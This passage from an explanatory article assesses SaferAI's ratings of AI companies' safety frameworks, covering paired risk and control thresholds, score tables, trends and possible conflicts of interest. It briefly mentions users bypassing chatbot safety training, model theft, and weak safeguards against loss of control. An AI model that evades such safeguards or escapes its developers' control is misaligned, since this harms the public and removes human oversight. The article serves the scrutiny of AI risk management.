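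The company derives pairs of thresholds from these models. One threshold is for a key risk indicator, usually a test of what the AI model can do. The other is for a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as how many times a month users get past a chatbot's safety training. Once an AI model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second. If they can't, development stops until they can. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

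In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company wants to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Once its model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it must protect the model to "security level 3" on a scale of how hard a model is to steal. Some more invented figures show how a company could match a security level to a score. Suppose experts think that a gang that stole this model would have a 10% chance of doing that much damage within the year. The company then has to keep the chance of theft below 10%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If the next model solves 80% of the tasks and the experts raise their estimate to 25%, the chance of theft must stay below 4%. If the company cannot protect its model that well, it has to pause.

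Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the main training run, partly because good security takes a long time to build and partly because people under pressure to meet a release date will be tempted to compromise. During training, the company would then mainly have to measure the model's capabilities and let experts probe it for unforeseen dangers.

### Are rough probabilities better than none?

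SaferAI's main argument for numbers is that companies already rely on them without saying so. It describes a conversation its staff have often had about whether Anthropic's third-level safeguards are good enough. One person objects that a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people and is quite likely despite the safeguards. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when asked, calls that acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and holding back AI has risks too. The two disagree about how likely the attack is and perhaps about how much risk is worth taking. A company that publishes only a capability threshold has taken a position on both questions that outsiders can't see.

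SaferAI suspects that some companies do make such estimates privately but don't publish them because the numbers would look unserious.

Numerical estimates of AI risk might well look unserious, because nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Campos and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to quantify how capabilities translate into risks. SaferAI replies that nuclear engineers were once in a similar position. Their early estimates of accident risk were poor, but making them forced experts to publish their methods, which others could then criticise and improve. Over time, the engineers learned far more about how reactors fail and made them safer.

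This is a good answer to the complaint that rough estimates are useless, but a weaker one to the worry that they could do harm. Reactor engineers could collect failure records for pumps and valves, while much of the risk from AI depends on people who deliberately look for weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to put the risk at 0.8% when the limit is 1%, and SaferAI expects companies in a race to underestimate their risks. So the procedure needs someone outside the company to check the estimates, at least until there is enough data to expose a bad one. SaferAI has started its own research on quantifying the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

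### How the scoring works

For the March 2026 version, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised to publish one around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known and unknown risks, and models of how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the risk tolerance and the paired thresholds.
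- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and whether anyone checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the public learns.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining every score, with quotations from the frameworks and suggested improvements.

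| | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
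| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver scored between 10% and 18%.

The companies did worst on the part of the ratings that Campos cares about most. None of them stated a risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its misuse threshold at a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither said what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to bypass them.

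Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Companies were much better at specifying who decides whether to release a model. xAI published the most detailed account of how a disaster might happen, listing five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but it had the lowest score, 5%, for what it would do to prevent one.

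### What a company could score today

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if, on every criterion, it adopted the best provision found in any rated company's framework. SaferAI uses it to show that companies could score much higher without inventing anything new. The overall ceiling is 51%, the average of the ceilings for the four groups (75%, 54%, 47% and 28%).

SaferAI's summary of the same study gives 54% instead, which may be closer to the truth. The 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation must be too low, because it equals OpenAI's own score even though other companies beat OpenAI on at least two criteria in the group. G42 scored 90% to OpenAI's 10% for saying how secure its models must be, and Google DeepMind scored 50% to OpenAI's 25% for showing that its thresholds keep risk within bounds. If the other three ceilings are correct, an overall figure of 54% would put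 this one at about 40%.

The error affects SaferAI's suggestion that companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but that good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. A ceiling of 40% would still be the lowest of the four, but companies would have about twice as much to copy as SaferAI's figures imply.

### Why some scores fell

In the first round, SaferAI graded six companies out of five. As Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported, Anthropic came first with 2.2 and xAI last with zero, because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. In July 2025, TIME reported the second-round scores as percentages. They can be compared by converting the earlier marks:

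| | October 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | below Google DeepMind | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The figure for Google DeepMind is approximate. It comes from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reports that the company scored twice as high as Meta in the first round.

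Anthropic's score fell nine points partly because SaferAI had changed what it measured. In 2024 it gave credit for anything a company had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. From 2025 it counted only the safety framework, because it wanted to judge lasting commitments and thought the old method favoured large companies that publish a lot. It also added governance to the ratings. Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish a great deal of safety research, so they had the most to lose from the change. SaferAI also took marks off Anthropic for the narrowed rule on theft by insiders, but the published scores don't show how much of the fall this explains.

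The changes since July 2025 are easier to interpret. SaferAI traced several of xAI's losses to a new version of xAI's safety framework, which no longer committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and often replaced "would" with "may". Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer, for example by replacing the names of three internal councils that oversee safety decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Its total score still stayed at 20%, so a company can weaken several commitments without changing its total.

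Anthropic and Meta each lost a point although neither had changed its framework. A score can therefore shift by about a point when SaferAI rereads the same document, and only one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, and Meta from Google DeepMind. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would change the total by about 0.4 points, and three such changes would close the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

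The score for Anthropic is also out of date. SaferAI assessed the policy of May 2025, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called this the policy's most significant update yet. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes regular risk reports and rules for external review of them. SaferAI doesn't appear to have scored any of these versions. Anthropic would probably lose marks for dropping the pause commitment, on which it had scored 50%, and gain some for external review, so its total could rise or fall.

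### Promises and conduct

SaferAI says it scores what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. In July 2025, for example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Under this method, a detailed framework will score well even if nobody follows it, and a company with a short one will do badly however careful its staff are. SaferAI also doesn't judge whether a commitment is any good, so a company can get full marks for a clear danger threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI.

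Amazon came first for security in SaferAI's ratings, with 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. Naver, a South Korean company that scored 10% overall, got 90% for giving its board the final decision. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. The leaders may be able to learn from these companies, but SaferAI also suggests that ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are not yet dangerous enough for those promises to be tested.

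Other raters disagree with SaferAI about Meta and Google DeepMind because they look at more than the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes concrete ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and commits the company to watching for new ones, while Google DeepMind's is more hedged. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what companies are doing about safety, Google DeepMind got 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% for planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities.

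The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, also rates companies on current harms, information sharing and preparations for superhuman AI. In July 2025 its reviewers gave Google a C minus and Meta a D. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, still behind Google DeepMind in third, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Someone choosing which company to trust should probably give more weight to these broader ratings, but SaferAI's scores are more useful for finding sentences in a framework that need rewriting.

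All three raters put the companies well below a good mark, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet among the materials for its July 2025 index, has criteria that closely match SaferAI's, down to the numbering, so at least part of that index seems to have drawn on SaferAI's method. That December, the institute added its own evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), where reviewers reported that companies' safety practices persistently fell short of their published frameworks.

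### Did the ratings change anything?

Campos told Chow that the ratings might push companies to improve, and hoped that xAI would publish something within six months. xAI and Meta both published frameworks four months later, in February 2025. But both had promised in Seoul, before SaferAI had rated any companies, to publish one by the Paris summit that February. The ratings may have encouraged them to write better frameworks, but there is no public evidence of this, and xAI weakened its framework within months of publishing it.

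Google DeepMind told TIME that the July 2025 ratings did not take all its safety work into account. SaferAI had deliberately left some of that work out. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

Companies also have a growing reason to ignore SaferAI's advice. California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework. This makes commitments more credible, but it also makes vague commitments safer to publish than specific ones, and SaferAI marks vague ones down. A company can avoid being rated by not publishing a framework. SaferAI rated Mistral, France's leading AI company, "very weak" in 2024, then dropped it from its table because Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

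### SaferAI's independence

SaferAI certainly changed one framework, that of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 says it built the framework in collaboration with SaferAI and METR, and in a press release it credited them with helping to shape its governance and its plans for reducing risk. SaferAI then scored the framework, disclosing its role in footnotes, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

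A score of 24% doesn't suggest favouritism, and the median would still be 18% without G42. G42 has more effect on the peer ceiling, because it got 90% for having a management committee responsible for risk, while the next best company got 25%. It also led on outside audits. SaferAI argues that companies could reach the ceiling by copying their peers, but it may have helped write some of the provisions they would copy. Those provisions could still be good, but G42 is weaker evidence that a company would adopt them without SaferAI's help.

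Campos has also criticised the companies SaferAI rates. He told TIME that Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information was an "egregious failure", and that Anthropic's last-minute change to its policy was "very bad process". In a forum comment, posting as simeon_c, he accused Anthropic of being very willing to take dangerous steps to gain power, and said he trusted Google DeepMind slightly more to do what was right for AI safety. He thought a large company was less likely to take such steps alone and more likely to obey regulators, and he admired Google's research on assessing risk. SaferAI nevertheless ranked Anthropic first and Google DeepMind fifth, so his opinions seem unlikely to have biased the scores. His comment also suggests that a good framework counted for little when he decided which company to trust.

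According to Chow, SaferAI's main funders in 2024 were Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies too. Both SaferAI and the institute rank Anthropic first. Tallinn's ties to all three are a possible conflict of interest, though nothing suggests that they affected the scores.

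SaferAI has published the reasons for its scores, so readers can check them for bias. Anyone who thinks G42's committee deserved 50% can read the passage SaferAI quoted and recalculate the total. But few people will work through 100,000 words, and the final scores don't show how much SaferAI's reviewers disagreed at first, because they discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. A second team could test how much the scores depend on the reviewer by scoring a few of the frameworks without seeing SaferAI's marks.
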